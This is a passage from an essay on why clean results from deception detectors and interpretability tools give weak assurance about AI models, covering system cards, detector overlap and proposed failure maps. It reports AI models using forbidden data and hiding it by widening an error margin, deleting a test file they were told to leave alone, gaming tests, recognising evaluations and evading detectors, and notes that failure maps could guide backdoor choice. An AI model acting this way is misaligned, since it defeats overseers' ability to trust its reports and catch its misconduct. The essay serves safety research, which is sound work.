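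Researchers can also label examples by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to deceive someone, the label is rarely in doubt, and Smith and colleagues accept that this works for current models, which struggle to carry out complex deception without writing out a plan. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write about it. A detector could therefore score perfectly by recognising written talk about deception, and we still wouldn't know how often it catches deception that the model leaves unwritten.

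Researchers can also train a false belief into a model and then train it to conceal that belief. They still need to check that the model acquired the belief, but asking it no longer works once it has learned to conceal. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect other behaviour. For example, a model trained to believe that the user is a woman might give different advice even if it never reveals the belief. Studying AI agents as they carry out tasks offers similar evidence, because an agent's actions can contradict its words, but cases that arise naturally tend to have more competing explanations.

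A detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they point out that nobody could show it without trustworthy examples of strategic lies. The detector would also need the two kinds of lie to have something in common inside the model, and they may not. A chess program can often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without any component that represents them, because it finds them through its general search for good moves. If deception arises in a similar way, a detection curve measured on one kind would not apply to another. Training a network against a detector may also move the failure boundary, if the network learns to evade the detector while still deceiving.

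These problems are worst for the broad question of whether a model is deceptive. Researchers can more easily label a specific act, such as an agent altering a software test so that its code passes. Smith and colleagues suggest that detecting specified behaviours in current models may be more tractable. If a method finds none of those behaviours, the result supports a claim only about them.

### Is interpretability an independent check?

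Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that without a breakthrough, neither interpretability nor behavioural tests will provide highly reliable safeguards for AI systems far more capable than people. By high reliability he meant something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He had previously thought interpretability could achieve this.

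His reasons include the errors in current tools and the lack of ground truth. He also suspects that models contain a long tail of messy special cases alongside their cleaner mechanisms, and he doesn't know whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough to rule out deception in the rest. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it isn't, which fits the difference between a weak method finding a problem and finding none. His prediction is about future research, and he is unsure of it, particularly if AI systems do much of that research.

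Nanda doubts that developers using current methods could make up for the gaps in a nearly complete explanation by running only the part of the model they understood and discarding the rest. An SAE's reconstruction can carry unexplained information in the exact strengths of its features, so developers might keep the harmful part without knowing it.

He still thinks interpretability is worth having as one of several layers of defence. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, describes the hope as detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other techniques filling the gaps. If the misses are unrelated, such a method would detect a harmful concept 81% of the time the model used it. Over many uses, the chance of detecting the concept at least once would approach 90% but never exceed it, because the method would always miss the other 10% of concepts.

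The value of an extra check depends on whether it misses the same things as the others. Suppose an interpretability method and a behavioural test each detect 80% of harmful mechanisms, with a 5% false alarm rate. If the initial risk of a harmful mechanism is 10%, one clean result lowers it to about 2.3%. If the two checks fail independently, both miss only 4% of mechanisms, and two clean results lower the risk to about 0.5%. If half of each check's misses are mechanisms that neither can detect, and the other misses are independent, both miss about 11%, and two clean results lower the risk only to about 1.3%. If the checks always miss the same mechanisms, the second adds no reassurance.

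There is good reason to expect checks of a model's activations to be partly independent of checks of its outputs. Developers put much effort into training a model's outputs and usually much less into training its activations to look harmless, so the activations of a model trained to sound honest might still reveal deception. But a detector trained on chain-of-thought labels may miss the same unspoken deceptions as a person who reads the chain of thought. The two checks would then share a common cause of failure, as the speed sensors on flight 447 did.

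Researchers could measure how much two methods' misses overlap by running both on the same 100 planted mechanisms. If each method misses 20 and the misses are independent, both should miss about four of the same mechanisms. Eleven shared misses would suggest a shared weakness. This test needs no extra models, but researchers would have to publish which mechanisms each method missed as well as how many.

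### Interpretability in system cards

AI developers publish their safety tests in documents called system cards. Anthropic experimented with interpretability tools when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and it reported a much larger effort in its April card for Claude Mythos Preview. During Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts of the model's work and measured SAE features linked to concepts such as deception and cheating. It flagged transcripts in which a feature reached the top 1% of its usual range, had a Claude model sort them and filter out the uninteresting ones, and reviewed the most worrying groups by hand. In one transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation became active while the model searched for files that might show how its task would be graded.

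The monitoring found real problems, some of which Anthropic corrected. But Anthropic reports no review of transcripts below the cut-off, so these results don't show how many similar episodes the monitoring missed.

Anthropic also looked for signs that the model recognised safety tests as tests, since a model that does might behave better than usual. It used an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. In 83.0% of the model's turns, Anthropic found no sign of this awareness in either the verbalizer's descriptions or the model's own writing. It found some sign in 7.6% and couldn't classify the rest. When counted by whole conversation instead of by turn, only 71.3% were free of unspoken awareness.

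As a control, Anthropic ran the same analysis on about 2,700 turns from ordinary internal use and found signs of awareness in seven, or 0.3%. This control is useful, but most of the ordinary conversations were not high-stakes, and Anthropic warns that false alarms could be more common in those that are. The detection rate is still unknown, so the 83.0% figure doesn't show how often the model was really unaware.

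Two episodes show that a clean reading can be interpreted as evidence about the model or as a limitation of the method. In one, the model had instructions not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer and used it, then widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. No worrying feature was active when it wrote the search, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the leak was accidental. In the other episode, the model deleted a test file that it had been told not to modify. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to grading at about 10% of the tokens, but Anthropic found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned one.

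Both interpretations are reasonable. In the database case, features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared, which suggests the SAE could detect something relevant in that transcript. This is only a partial control, because a feature for possessing secret information may have nothing to respond to until the model has some. But if the SAE lacks a feature for graders, it may lack others too. The auditor learned of this gap only because another tool gave a different result, so a null result from the SAE should count for less when no other tool has been used.

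Anthropic warns that the verbalizer's output may include invented details, and trusts it mainly when the same concept appears repeatedly. A separate probe for test awareness was noisy, and its results agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's. The two tools may detect different things, or at least one of them may often be wrong.

In another experiment, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal directions associated with awareness of being tested. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly through cooperation with users who had harmful aims. Random directions had smaller effects, so the increase wasn't just due to disturbing the model. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. This is somewhat reassuring, but only if the suppression removed most of the awareness. Anthropic reports a decrease in the awareness that the model expressed, which may not be all of it. This experiment, like much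 of the interpretability work in the card, used an earlier version of the model.

Such limits can be hard to see in a card's main conclusions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states in its summary that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties", after noting that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, posed very low alignment risk. A comparison like this carries over any mistake in the earlier assessment, because a problem that the tests missed in Fable 5 wouldn't be new if Opus 5 had it too.

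*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, praises the card as thorough and honest about its limits. But it objects that chain-of-thought monitoring misses reasoning that never appears in the text, that the card underestimates test awareness, and that the evaluators come largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The last objection also applies to the Claude model that sorted the Mythos Preview transcripts. These objections make some of the clean results weaker evidence than they appear, but they don't show that the models are unsafe, as the critique also says of Opus 4.8.

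### What reporting standards would require

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that interpretability researchers declare their queries, allowed explanations and error measure in advance, report the remaining error with its uncertainty, and run null tests.

This would make positive findings much more trustworthy but would protect less against misses. The null tests measure false alarms, and the average error can stay low even when an explanation omits a rare mechanism. If each error lies between 0 and 1 and a backdoor affects one query in 10,000, omitting the backdoor from the explanation raises the average error by at most 0.0001. An auditor would need to include queries chosen to trigger backdoors, which is difficult when she doesn't know the trigger.

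In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose that interpretability claims should be falsifiable (a test could prove them wrong), reproducible (they hold across repeated runs and new inputs) and predictive (researchers can use them to anticipate failures). They argue that many claims based on SAEs fall short of these criteria. One study they cite used chat conversations to find a feature linked to refusing requests, but the feature didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

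One of their examples shows how a wrong label can cause an auditor to miss a bias. A model translates "the doctor" into Spanish and chooses the masculine form. Suppose that in its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that controls the choice could then be responding to doctors or to men, and an auditor couldn't tell which from the training data. An auditor who labels it "men" will find no bias about professions, but one who labels it "doctors" will. Testing the neuron on sentences about male nurses or female doctors would distinguish the two possibilities.

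Reproducibility alone is a weak requirement for clean readings, because a method that can't detect a problem will find nothing every time. Falsifiability helps more if the auditor says in advance what would count against her conclusion. Another team can test the claim "this method would have found a backdoor that affects one request in 1,000" by planting such a backdoor, whereas "we found no deception" is hard to disprove. Neither proposal makes such a test central, though both are compatible with it. Barez and colleagues also propose a common framework for evaluating interpretability claims, and list false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks.

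### What a failure map would add, and what it would cost

A published failure map would give a method's detection and false alarm rates for different kinds of target, at different strengths and in different networks. It would also mark untested combinations. Someone reading a system card could then look up how likely the method was to find a particular kind of mechanism, instead of guessing from a few successful examples.

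Even a modest map would require hundreds of models. Five behaviours, two ways of training them into a network and four strengths make 40 combinations. Under the 29-out-of-29 rule, showing 90% detection for each would take 1,160 models, and AuditBench's 56 would cover fewer than two combinations. Fitting a curve across the strengths, as aircraft engineers do, would reduce the total to 600, assuming 60 models for each of the ten pairings of behaviour and training method. Showing a false alarm rate of 5% or less would require another 59 harmless models, with no false alarms. Much of this work might need repeating for each new family of networks.

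Publishing a map of a method's failures could also help an attacker choose a backdoor that the method tends to miss. Developers could share the most sensitive parts only with auditors, but then fewer people could check them. It would make sense to start mapping with the behaviours for which a clean result would change a decision.

The strongest objection is that a map can include only the variables somebody thought to test. Makers of blood tests had little reason to worry about high doses of biotin until patients began taking them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a harmful mechanism differs from everything on the map, and that the method is no better than chance at finding such mechanisms. If it detects 90% of the others, a clean reading lowers a 10% risk to about 3.1%, rather than the 1.2% it would reach if the method detected 90% of all harmful mechanisms. Even if it detected all of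 the others, the risk would still be about 2.2%, and more testing within the map would not lower it further.

Researchers can roughly estimate how much these unknown variables matter by having a second team plant mechanisms using its own methods, without telling the people who made the map. If the map predicts 90% detection and the method finds only 18 of the second team's 30 mechanisms, auditors should assume a detection rate closer to 60%, which would leave a risk of about 4.5% after a clean reading. The two teams might still overlook the same variable, especially if they learned from the same papers, so it would help to choose a second team with a different background.
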